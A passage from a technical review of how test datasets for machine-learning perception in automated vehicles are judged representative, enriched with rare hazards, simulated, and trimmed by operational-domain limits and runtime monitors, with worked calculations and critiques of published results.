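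They turned to such measures because the usual statistical test failed. The chi-squared test asks whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce, and its statistic grows with the number of cases:

χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Suppose the target is 50 per cent day and 50 per cent night. With 100 cases, a set with 59 per cent day passes a significance test at the usual 5 per cent level. With 1.97 million cases, the number of rows in the collision-avoidance data, a set with 50.2 per cent day fails by a wide margin. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, and these rows are not, because they come from successive moments of the same simulated encounters.

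Stefani and colleagues divide χ² by n and take the square root to remove the effect of sample size. They call the result Cramér's V and treat values below 0.2 as good. The relative altitude of the two aircraft failed on the KL divergence, at 1.04, but passed on V, at 0.17. The V figure is hard to believe. By the published formula, the TVD can never exceed half of V, which would be 0.08 here, but the altitudes, as described earlier, cluster much more tightly than the target. The paper's discussion mentions a further division by the degrees of freedom, which would make V about ten times smaller with 100 bins. If that explains the figure, the published formula gives about 1.7, and altitude fails on both measures.

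A dataset can pass all of these checks for each parameter separately and still contain combinations of parameters at the wrong frequencies. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps its training and test data close to a mix taken from real driving, with about 9 per cent of the data recorded at night and 5 per cent on snow or ice. Those figures are consistent with any share of night driving on snow or ice from 0 to 5 per cent. If the two conditions were independent, the share would be about 0.45 per cent, but the real figure is probably higher because winter nights are long.

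### An operational mix known only from a sample

In the example, the operational shares were known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and the estimates are worst for rare conditions. If fog appears in 3 of 100 independent observations, its true share could plausibly lie between 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. The detector's miss rate in operation could then be from 1.7 to 3.2 per cent, even if the tester knew its miss rate in each condition exactly.

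Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore combine the observations with a prior belief about each condition's share:

estimated share = (s × prior share + observations of the condition) / (s + all observations)

The prior strength s works like a number of imaginary observations. Because it is hard to say how much to trust the prior, the tester calculates the distance at both ends of a range of s, such as 5 to 20. The two distances form an interval, and a wide interval indicates that the tester needs more operational data.

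For the shuttle, suppose 100 observations match the true shares exactly, and the prior gives every condition 25 per cent, as the paper suggests when no credible information exists. The estimated share of fog is then 4.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the TVD of the equal-numbers test is 0.38 to 0.43. The true TVD of 0.45 lies outside this interval because the prior pulls the estimate towards the test's own mix. The interval also understates the uncertainty because it leaves out chance variation in the observations. With 10,000 observations, the prior has little effect and the interval narrows to 0.449 to 0.450.

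The paper's example has five factors with two values each, giving 32 categories: clear or adverse weather, motorway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speeds up to or above 50 km/h. Some assumed frequencies depend on other factors. For example, adverse weather occurs in 25 per cent of motorway driving but 37.5 per cent of urban driving. The test suite contains 1,600 artificial scenarios, deliberately weighted towards difficult conditions. Adverse weather, for instance, has 1.4 times its normal weight and night 1.25 times. The reported TVD is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and the JSD is at most 0.00004. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is highly representative.

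A suite with so much deliberate oversampling should not come this close. Calculated directly from the published frequencies and weights, the TVD between the suite and the assumed operational mix is about 0.11. The paper lists no separate operational observations, and its results behave as if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios had served as the observations. The estimated operational mix would then be the suite itself with a slight pull towards the prior, and the distance would be

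s / (s + 1,600) × distance between suite and prior

This formula reproduces how the published distances grow between strengths of 5 and 20, but matching their size requires a starting distance of 0.37 instead of 0.11. Real observations would also vary by chance. Even if the proportions in operation exactly matched the suite's, 1,600 independent observations would typically differ from them by a TVD of about 0.05, more than ten times the highest published value.

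This objection does not rule out the method, as long as the operational counts come from a source other than the test suite. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the counts and the test suite often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases they share.

### Frequencies for a domain too large to count

Counting how often each category occurs is feasible for thirty-two categories, but a realistic ODD has millions of combinations, most of which will never appear in a sample. Wiesbrock therefore uses the probabilistically extended ontology, a structured description of the domain, to calculate the probability of each class of situations from simpler frequencies.

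The modeller first enters marginal frequencies, meaning how often each value occurs regardless of everything else. For example, weather services publish how often it snows in Germany over a year. Sometimes the modeller can use a formula instead of a table of frequencies. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves, so a program can recalculate the shares of "weak" and "strong" wind whenever the modeller moves the boundary between them.

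The modeller then describes how the values depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as a rule that it never snows in warm weather. Suppose 40 per cent of operating time is cold and 5 per cent is snowy. If the two were independent, 3 per cent of operating time would be both warm and snowy. Under the rule, all the snow falls in cold periods, so 12.5 per cent of cold time is snowy. The marginal frequencies of cold and snow do not change.

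Other dependencies are tendencies. High-speed railway lines usually have long, gentle curves, and urban lines have short, sharp ones. The modeller numbers the classes in order and states a function F that gives the expected class j of one property for each class i of the other. An algorithm then searches for the joint probabilities p(i, j) that respect both marginals and minimise

Σ p(i, j) × |j − F(i)|

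This keeps as much probability as possible close to the function. A noise setting weakens the link between the two properties, making them independent at full noise. The software combines all these pieces into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each property's probabilities depend on the properties that point to it. It then draws test cases from the network.

The weak point is the noise setting. If it rains 20 per cent of the time and the light is poor 30 per cent of the time, rain and poor light occur together in 20 per cent of all situations under a strict link between them, but in only 6 per cent under full noise. The separate frequencies of rain and poor light are the same in both cases, so published statistics on each cannot show which figure is right. Wiesbrock notes that one can check such settings against recorded data, for example with correlation tests. This check is essential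 for combinations that are difficult for the system.

Wiesbrock's worked example is an automatic train. Each track belongs to one of several categories (10 per cent are urban lines and 40 per cent are freight lines) and consists of three to seven parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The model also includes weather, signals, stations, forests and two roads with cars crossing the track. The example shows that one person can write down a domain of this size, but it does not show that the frequencies are right. Many of the frequencies are uniform for simplicity, and the modelled cars do not slow down as they approach the crossing.

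The ontology could divide people by height, clothing and posture indefinitely. Wiesbrock's rule is to stop once every case in a class is about equally likely to fail. The rule comes from conventional software testing, where a tester of car brakes may treat 3.1 and 4.9 km/h as the same case if the brakes should behave alike at both. Testers can apply it roughly by splitting a class in two and comparing the failure rates. How finely the classes must be divided depends on the network. If one detector does equally well on people in dark and light coats but another does not, a domain model that puts both groups in one class may be fine enough for the first detector but too coarse for the second.

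### Experiments against combinatorial selection

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, report two experiments on how the selection of cases affects the score. In the first, they tested an object detector on images chosen to cover all combinations of two, three or four properties, and on random samples of the same size. The more properties they combined, the less the chosen images resembled the original data. They conclude that images chosen this way will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

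The second experiment used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent. Selecting test data uniformly across the attributes gave a significantly different result. Selections that matched the marginal frequencies came much closer to the developer's figure, whether those frequencies came from the dataset or from web statistics and the researchers' own estimates. Adding dependencies between the attributes brought the result closer still. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) describe the experiments in full in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* and also conclude that the statistics of the test data strongly influence the result.

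The rough estimates worked, which suggests that testers can get useful frequencies without access to the developer's data. But Wiesbrock and Großmann drew the pedestrian test sets from the network's training data and judged each set by how close its score came to the developer's. The result shows that a matching mix reproduces the developer's score, but not whether that score would hold on a real street. Wiesbrock's 2026 report still lists a test on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods as the next step.

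### Where the reference frequencies come from

Stefani and colleagues rank the sources developers should use for each parameter: real operational data if they exist, then reference simulations, then a physical argument, then expert knowledge or standards. A parameter with none of these counts as undefined until someone investigates further.

A physical argument for a target distribution can be sound, yet matching that target may show little about whether the data represent operation. In the paper's demonstration, the time left until the aircraft are closest should be spread evenly because the simulator records each countdown at a fixed rate. The data matched this target almost perfectly, but any countdown recorded at a fixed rate would do the same.

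For road vehicles, *Representativeness of Driving Data* (Hiller, 2024) describes a method that takes road types from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and weather from the German weather service, and matches both to traffic volumes and accident records. The method then reports which conditions, alone or in combination, a driving dataset contains too often or too rarely, and calculates how many more kilometres would balance it. For example, if 500 of 10,000 recorded kilometres are in rain and the reference share is 20 per cent, the fleet needs to record another 1,875 kilometres in rain.

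These shares can depend heavily on the unit used. Motorways might make up 2 per cent of a region's road length but carry 30 per cent of its traffic, so a map alone would give them far too little weight. Shares of distance and time also differ. A car that drives half its kilometres at 120 km/h on motorways and half at 30 km/h in towns spends 80 per cent of its time in towns, and a camera with a fixed frame rate records 80 per cent of its images there. Those images already have the right mix if the safety target is set in failures per hour, but if it is set in failures per kilometre, town and motorway should each count for half.

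Accident records, unlike traffic counts, show how often a condition occurs among crashes. Most of those crashes involve human drivers, and the conditions that are difficult for them may differ from those that are difficult for a camera. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compares US crash records with data from volunteers' cars fitted with recording equipment. The estimates from crash records count vehicles, so a crash between two cars can count twice. The estimates from volunteers' cars count crashes per recorded mile and need weights because the volunteers differ from the national population.

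Fleet recordings have a similar bias because they come from wherever the company happened to drive. The German study *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen* therefore builds on the methods of observational surveys to plan recordings that are representative from the start.

The frequencies in a test dataset should sometimes differ from those met in operation. Wiesbrock and Großmann argue that if skin colour should make no difference to a system, the test dataset should represent all skin colours equally, whatever their shares in the population.

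### When conditions change after deployment

A test set matches the conditions of a particular place and period. If the share of pedestrians the shuttle meets in fog rises from 3 to 10 per cent in November, and the shares for other conditions shrink in proportion, the miss rate rises from 2.18 to 3.47 per cent. The yearly average may still be correct, but it understates the risk to someone crossing the road that month.

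Testers can get the new rate by reweighting their existing results, as long as the scenes within each condition still look similar to the system. If the town replaces its street lamps, "clear night" may keep its 20 per cent share but look quite different to a camera, in which case the old miss rate of 3 per cent would no longer apply. The arrival of electric scooters would be a worse problem, because a list of weather and light conditions would not show that anything had changed.

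Operators can watch for changes in frequency by logging the conditions and calculating the TVD from the original mix each month, but they have to allow for chance. With 200 independent observations, the shuttle's log would typically give a TVD of about 0.04 even if nothing had changed, and the November fog accounts for only 0.07. With 20,000 observations, chance contributes less than 0.004. Tracking the fog share alone would also reveal the change sooner, because the TVD adds up the noise from all four conditions.

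Many developers do not monitor for such drift at all. Schweighofer and colleagues list a lack of controls for it among the common problems they found when auditing AI systems.

### Whether a representative test is enough

Wiesbrock holds that a test set should include critical situations in proportion to their probability, just as it should normal ones. This is right for estimating how often a system fails. A customer who is told of a failure rate of 2 per cent expects that rate on their own streets, and a large random sample provides an estimate of it without anyone first listing the conditions.

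A representative test set contains too few pedestrians in fog to measure the miss rate there precisely. Of 1,000 pedestrians, about 30 are in fog. If the detector misses six of them, the true miss rate in fog could be between 8 and 39 per cent. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall miss rate, but it may matter for the harm. Fog accounts for 3 per cent of the pedestrians the shuttle encounters and 28 per cent of its misses. If a miss in fog is ten times as likely to be fatal as any other miss, because the safety driver cannot see the person either, fog accounts for 79 per cent of the deaths.

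Dangerous situations on clear days can be rarer still. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) simulates another car cutting in ahead of an automated one, varying the gap between the cars, up to 90 metres, and their relative speed. When the researchers drew 100 cases according to how often human drivers produce them, the cases clustered around ordinary manoeuvres. Almost none fell in the region where the automated car crashes, because its natural frequency is close to zero. If one in 100,000 cut-ins fell in such a region, a tester would need about 300,000 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one from it.

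Treating a good distance score as a target for the whole test set can therefore reduce safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest adjusting a test set until its distance from operation is acceptably small. In their own example, this would mean removing the extra night and bad-weather scenarios that they had added because those conditions matter most. The distance is useful for the part of the test that estimates the overall failure rate. For the shuttle, 299 pedestrians in fog without a miss would be enough to show a miss rate below 1 per cent in fog, but representative sampling would require about 10,000 pedestrians to include that many in fog.

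## Adding rare and dangerous cases on purpose

A tester who needs 299 pedestrians in fog can search old recordings for fog, send a car out on foggy mornings or add fog to clear images, instead of waiting for them to turn up among 10,000 random pedestrians. The result is a stress set, a test set built to contain a larger share of difficult cases than the system would meet in operation.

### Ranking recordings by risk

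*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes risk-informed slice coverage (RISC), a protocol for choosing frames from existing recordings. It rates whole frames, while the collision-based scores described earlier rate single people and objects.

The protocol starts with a list of hazards. Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for 15 to 25 dangerous conditions for pedestrian detection in German cities, reviewed the answers by hand and kept those that a simple program could recognise. For example, a dark image counts as night, and a detected person close to a detected vehicle counts as possible occlusion. Hüger dropped the slice for pedestrians at crossings because no simple signal identified it reliably, so the test does not cover that hazard, although it is as real as the others.

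Each remaining slice gets a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is the harm a miss could cause, and exposure is how plausible the condition is within the ODD. Detectability is how easily the system should cope with the condition. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. For example, a frame with small pedestrians, a crowd and possible occlusion scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46. The highest-scoring frames form the test set.

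Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of real driving scenes, with a budget of 200 frames. The table compares the ranking with a random sample and with a simple rule that imitates a person picking obvious hazards. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 frames | Random 200 | Simple rule, 200 | Top 200 by risk |
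|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Night | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrians | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

The ranking found every frame with possible occlusion, but the pool contained only two night frames, so no ranking could supply more. The ranking also left out all three frames with glare, which the simple rule included. At least 249 frames scored 0.15 or more because they contained small pedestrians, so a frame with only glare, which scored 0.11, could not reach the top 200.

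Part of the problem is that Hüger gave glare and blur low weights because they seldom appeared in the 1,000 frames. Exposure should reflect how often a condition occurs in the operational design domain (ODD). If it is based on the recordings instead, conditions missing from them get lower priority. Reserving a minimum number of places for each slice, which Hüger suggests for future work, would bring the glare frames back, but more night frames would have to come from new recordings.

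The protocol's last step is to report the results together with the slices that have too little evidence. Hüger names night and glare as such slices, but this step sets no minimum number of cases.

### What the discovery rate measures

The main result is the "critical failure discovery rate", the share of selected frames that contain at least one missed pedestrian and belong to at least one risk slice. It was 34.0 per cent in the random sample and 98.5 per cent in the ranked set.

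The second condition accounts for most of the rise. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice and cannot count as discoveries, whatever the detector misses in them. A random sample of 200 will contain about 73 of the 366 tagged frames, so its discovery rate could reach only about 37 per cent on average. The actual rate was 34.0 per cent, or 68 frames. If the sample contained the expected 73 tagged frames, the detector missed something in about 93 per cent of them, compared with 98.5 per cent in the ranked set, where every frame has a tag. A fairer comparison would draw 200 frames at random from the 366, and the ranking would then probably gain about five or six percentage points instead of 64.

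Even those few points are weak evidence about the weights, because the detector failed almost everywhere. Hüger used the smallest version of YOLOv8 on shrunken images, and it found only 100 of the 1,892 labelled pedestrians in the set chosen by the simple rule. A detector this weak misses someone in nearly every frame that shows several pedestrians. The ranking would get a better test from a detector that handled most of the tagged frames correctly.

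The miss rates show the opposite trend from the discovery rates. The detector missed 95.5 per cent of pedestrians in the random set, 94.7 per cent in the simple rule's set and 87.3 per cent in the ranked set, which was supposed to be the hardest. Hüger explains that the ranked set contains more frames in which the detector found at least one person. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and occlusion all depend on a detector's output, apparently that of the detector under test. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, the frame gets none of these tags and probably scores zero. The ranking therefore tends to exclude scenes in which the detector fails completely.

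The tags could instead come from a second detector, a laser scanner or the dataset's own labels. Hüger acknowledges the link between tagging and evaluation, and presents the figures as a measure of how productive the search was, not how robust the detector is.

### Looking for cases that lower the score

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, judge new cases by their results. They borrow the idea from software testing, where a good test case is one that can reveal a defect, such as a division by zero. Their process has four steps:

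1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the kind of defect it could expose.
2. Calculate the measure and add cases if it falls short of its target.
3. Run the system on the new cases. If its score drops, the cases are useful.
4. Repeat with another measure, to find other kinds of defect.

Sahu and Carlan applied this to a network that segments railway tracks by deciding what each pixel shows. The 1,000 test images contained 712 of the 714 listed pairs of labels (99.7 per cent coverage), but no image showed fog, which was not on the list. When they added artificial fog to all the images, the mean IoU fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent. With random pixel noise, it fell to about 5 per cent.

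Their other network, which recognises stop signs, missed 3.3 per cent of them in the original images and 32.6 per cent with artificial snow added. It missed 98.3 per cent in images altered to produce patterns of neuron activity that the test set lacked.

Testers cannot choose new cases only because they lower the model's score, since a completely black image would lower it most. A new case also has to lie inside the ODD and have a correct answer that someone can determine. Snow on a stop sign meets both conditions. The noise result matters only if a working camera can produce that much noise, and the images made for neuron coverage may not resemble anything a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether artificially created defects can occur in the ODD. They leave open whether synthetic images can replace collected ones.

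Choosing cases by their results also distorts later tests. If testers keep only the cases a network gets wrong, its miss rate on them is 100 per cent by construction. Any retrained version will then seem better, even if it now fails on discarded cases that the old version got right. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the new snow images, including those the network handled correctly.

### Making the missing images

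Besides filling gaps, artificial images let a tester change one factor, such as the light, and keep everything else fixed, so any change in the score must come from that factor (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*). *Fail2Drive* (2026) does this for whole journeys in a driving simulator, pairing every unusual route with a normal one at the same place and with the same traffic. Recordings almost never contain such pairs, because a street recorded in fog usually also has different cars and people in it.

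In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) used this control to test a person detector in the dark. Fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the real test images were in the darkest range, below 100 electrons per pixel (a measure of how much light reached the sensor). The detector's score hardly changed with the light in these images, but with so few dark examples this was weak evidence that it worked in the dark. The researchers therefore took images of 500 brightly lit people and calculated what the same camera would have recorded at a series of lower light levels, including the noise that becomes visible when few photons arrive. As the light fell from 1,000 to 10 electrons per pixel, the detector's mean average precision fell from 30 per cent to 10 per cent or less, and below 3.5 electrons it detected nobody.

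They also checked whether artificially darkened images can substitute for images taken in low light. They compared 500 people in real low light with 500 other people of similar size in darkened images, and repeated the comparison three times. The scores were similar, except when the predicted box had to match the label very closely. This exception could be because labels drawn on dark images may be less accurate.

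This check supports the method at light levels that occur in the real images, but the detector failed completely at or below the bottom of that range. The researchers also matched the camera's gain, its amplification of the signal, to that of the real dark image in the check. They made no such adjustment in the experiment where the detector failed, although a real camera would normally raise its gain at night. The result is a good reason to record real people in very low light, but it does not yet prove that the detector fails there.

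AI image generators and editors can produce more varied scenes, but they may also make the labels wrong. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes tests of software that reports what is happening inside a car, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. When the researchers tried using AI programs to make their rendered scenes look more realistic, the programs sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera's viewpoint. If the software's answer about such an image doesn't match the label, the error may come from the edit rather than the software. The researchers used conventional rendering for their main tests because it preserves the position of every object.

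### Whether a simulated failure predicts a real one

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulation can be wrong. It gives a false alarm if the system fails in simulation but not on the road, and false confidence if the system passes in simulation but fails on the road. To measure both errors, testers have to run the same cases in simulation and in reality and compare the outcomes. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality that the paper reviews, only eight reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over.

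Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, compared simulated and physical runs of a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. They searched in simulation for patches of image noise that make the robot leave its track, then tried 60 of them on the physical robot. Each patch had two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

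| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one failed 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the comparisons. When the simulated robot passed, the real one still failed 47 per cent of the time. Although the real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably explains some of these failures, a pass in this simulation was very weak evidence of safety.

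Agreement rates can hide this difference. In the in-car tests, the researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby, and compared the software's answers on 12 features of each scene. The rendered and real answers were both right or both wrong for 89 per cent of the features. But if the software were right about 94 per cent of the features in both settings and its errors in one were unrelated to its errors in the other, the agreement would still be 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89 per cent. A tester needs to know how many of the software's errors in the rendered scenes also occurred in the real ones.

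The evidence on artificial weather depends on the kind of weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many segmentation networks on real street images taken in bad conditions and on clear images with artificial defects. They then calculated how strongly the two sets of scores correlated across the networks.

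| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 defects | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude from the average that nobody needs to photograph real bad weather. That is too optimistic for fog and night, where results on artificial images are a poor guide to which network will do better. On this evidence, Sahu and Carlan's result for snow deserves more trust than their result for fog, although the stop-sign network does a different task. Even a high correlation supports only comparisons between networks, so it does not establish that the stop-sign network would miss 32.6 per cent of signs in real snow.

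A network can also produce matching outputs for a real image and its synthetic twin for different reasons. A steering network might, for instance, follow the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked at which parts of an image determine a network's output. They searched for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a fixed amount, mapped where the change fell, and compared the maps for real street images and their synthetic twins. For all three networks they tested, there was practically no correlation between how well the outputs agreed and how well the maps agreed (−0.07 to −0.02 on 60 pairs from scenes that the image generators had not trained on). The maps are uncertain, and for two of the networks,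 making them with a second method changed the ranking of the image generators.

Using several simulators helps reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it appears in three simulators, which removes failures caused by the quirks of one simulator. The rule also discards real failures that only the most detailed simulator can reproduce, and these are common. *SimFusion* (2026) reports results from a more detailed simulator for a sample of tests that driving software had passed in a simple one. An emergency braking system failed 20 per cent of these tests, and another driving program failed 16 per cent. For a stress set, it is safer to treat a failure in any simulator as possibly real and check it on a test track.

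How much detail a simulation needs depends on which part of the system is being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulation can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but not for testing its perception, because shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce.

### From failures to failure rates

A stress set can show that a system fails and under which conditions, which is enough to justify a repair or a tighter ODD. The share of failures depends on how hard the testers searched, so it does not measure how often the system fails in operation. In the in-car tests, the same BMW prototype software got at least one feature wrong in 30 per cent of randomly generated scenes and in 62 per cent of those found by a guided search. Neither figure describes ordinary journeys, because even the random scenes combined seat belts, luggage and baby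 seats without regard to how often they occur together.

Testers can recover a rate by weighting, as described earlier, if they know each case's probability of entering the set. Hüger's ranking gives the top 200 frames a probability of one and the other 800 a probability of zero, so weighting cannot work. Adding 100 frames drawn at random from the 800 would solve this, because each of the 800 would have a one in eight chance of being drawn. Testers could then calculate a rate for the 1,000 frames, which would apply to the road only as far as those frames represent it. Artificial images have no selection probability, so someone has to find out separately how often people stand in light of 3.5 electrons per pixel.

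Simulation can still help to estimate a real failure rate if testers repeat some real drives in the simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) adapts a classical method for this, called control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real rate in the paired runs − b × (simulated rate in the paired runs − simulated rate in all runs)

If the paired runs are harder than usual, the simulated rate is higher in them than in all the simulated runs, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. The factor b depends on how closely the real and simulated results are related. With many simulated runs and the best value of b, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without simulation, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. 100 real drives are then as informative as about 280 without simulation if the correlation is 0.8, but only about 110 if it is 0.3.

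The real drives correct for the simulator's errors, so a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. For this to hold, the simulated runs must contain the same mix of conditions as the real drives, and the real drives must match the conditions in operation. If testers add stress cases to the simulated runs without weighting them, the simulated failure rate across all runs will rise and the formula will overstate the real failure rate.

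## When a case may be left out, and how to report it

Testers may leave out a kind of case only if the deployed system, or the people running it, can recognise that kind of case and handle it safely. For example, testers should leave snowstorm photographs out of a bus's safety score if its operator parks the bus whenever it snows, but they must count them if the bus would keep driving.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany and many other markets legally require automated vehicles to stay inside their ODD. For example, a vehicle that needs road markings should refuse to engage or promptly start a safe fallback on a road without them. Its network should not include roads that exceed its abilities. *Characterisation of AI*, a report from the British nuclear regulator ONR, also holds that monitors must limit AI systems.

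### What happens to the excluded cases in operation

Suppose an automated bus meets 3 per cent of its pedestrians in heavy snow, which its ODD excludes. Its detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in heavy snow and 1 per cent of other pedestrians. A test without heavy snow gives a miss rate of 1 per cent. If nothing stops the bus from driving in heavy snow, the miss rate in operation is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.57 per cent.

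A runtime monitor reduces this figure, but it makes mistakes of its own. Let q be the share of pedestrians met in the excluded condition, a the share of these that the monitor wrongly accepts, and r the share of all other pedestrians for which it wrongly rejects the scene. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, then

missed pedestrians = (1 − q) × (1 − r) × m + q × a × mₓ

rejected scenes = (1 − q) × r + q × (1 − a)

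where m and mₓ are the detector's miss rates in ordinary and excluded conditions. With a = 10 per cent and r = 5 per cent, the bus misses 0.98 per cent of pedestrians and hands over to its fallback in 7.6 per cent of encounters. Almost two-thirds of those handovers happen in weather that the bus is supposed to manage, because ordinary weather is so much more common than snow.

Each handover carries a risk, because the bus may stop in traffic or a remote driver may have to take over at short notice. If the fallback fails to protect the pedestrian in 2 per cent of handovers, the total rises by 0.15 percentage points to 1.13 per cent. A monitor that wrongly rejects half of all ordinary scenes would bring the total back to 1.57 per cent, the same as with no monitor. A developer who reports only the 1 per cent from the test leaves out the risks from snow and handovers.

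### Cases outside the ODD

To exclude a case as out-of-domain, testers need a written limit and a measurement showing that the case lies beyond it. If an ODD excludes "heavy rain" without giving a rainfall rate, a tester can exclude any rainy case where the detector failed by calling the rain heavy. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* offers a semi-automated method, FODSE, for fixing such vague definitions.

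Measurements also have errors. If the ODD requires at least 500 lux and a meter accurate to within 10 per cent reads 490, the true value may be on either side of the limit. The vehicle's light sensor will also have errors and will read some of these scenes as 500 lux or more, so they should stay in the test.

Developers usually abuse exclusions by moving the limit after seeing the results. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians, and 12 of the misses are among the 50 people recorded in rain above 4 millimetres an hour. If the developer now excludes such rain, the miss rate falls from 3.0 to 1.9 per cent. This can be sensible, provided the operator stops the service in heavier rain. But the developer chose the limit where failures clustered, so part of the improvement may be chance, and the developer can measure how much only with new recordings.

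EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask what a system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A developer who has discarded all out-of-domain records cannot answer these questions well, because those records are also the test cases for the monitor. Kaakai and colleagues instead move out-of-domain records to a different test.

### Cases that a runtime monitor rejects

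If the product contains a monitor, testers can run the monitor on every test case and score the detector only on the cases it accepts. They have to use the monitor's released version and threshold. In the Danish eye-screening study, specialists instead chose which images to leave out, and the program's own warning for poor images never appeared.

The image-quality checks described earlier did not keep both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections low. In the brain-tissue study by Fürtjes and colleagues, the built-in check accepted 92 per cent of the images that experts judged unsuitable. The stricter check accepted only 30 per cent but also rejected 23 per cent of the suitable images. Such checks judge only image quality, which is one part of an ODD. The domains that Christensen and colleagues derived from recorded flight conditions accepted hardly any invalid conditions but rejected about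 half of the valid ones. The test conditions were artificial, so the share of rejections in real flights could be much smaller.

Ünal and colleagues tried a more flexible monitor. They tested whether four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, could recognise the conditions in an ODD without special training. Such a monitor could cover a new condition as soon as somebody defined it. The list of conditions had 232 entries, including 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings and 12 types of weather. The models did best when the researchers gave them definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and split the task among specialised prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs.

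The main test gives little evidence of how such a monitor would perform on the road. Each picture was labelled only with its most prominent condition, so the researchers could measure recall but not false alarms. A model could wrongly report snow on a dry street without lowering its score, although in service that error would have stopped the bus. The pictures showed their conditions clearly and mostly by day, whereas a monitor has most difficulty with conditions near a limit, such as half-worn lane lines. With only ten pictures per condition, even a model that recognised all ten could have a true recall as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a second experiment, the models had to locate objects in an existing collection of street images, and the researchers measured precision as well as recall.

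A developer can also misuse a working monitor by making it too strict. Suppose a detector fails on 10 of 100 cases, and the monitor rejects 20 cases, including eight of the failures. The failure rate on accepted cases falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent (2 of 80), but somebody else now has to handle the 20 rejected cases. If the monitor rejected everything except the 30 easiest cases, the failure rate might be zero, but the product would be nearly useless. A score for accepted cases therefore means little unless the rejection rate is reported with it.

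### Cases without an established answer

Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer was. Two specialists may disagree about whether an eye is diseased, or a dark shape 200 metres away might be a person or a post. Testers should first try another source, such as a second examination, a laser scan or later frames of the same video. If the answer is still unclear, they should not count the system as right or wrong on that case, but they can still report how much the unresolved cases might change the results.

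For sensitivity, the range depends on the system's answers. Let u₊ be the number of unresolved cases that it flagged as positive and u₋ the number that it cleared:

lowest sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives + u₋)

highest sensitivity = (true positives + u₊) / (true positives + u₊ + false negatives)

The lowest possible sensitivity assumes that every unresolved case the program cleared was diseased and every one it flagged was healthy. The highest assumes the reverse. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 confirmed cases, and of 20 unresolved eyes it flags 12 and clears eight. Its sensitivity lies between 90/108 = 83 per cent and 102/112 = 91 per cent. Publishing only 90 per cent would hide that the sensitivity could be about seven points lower but only about one point higher.

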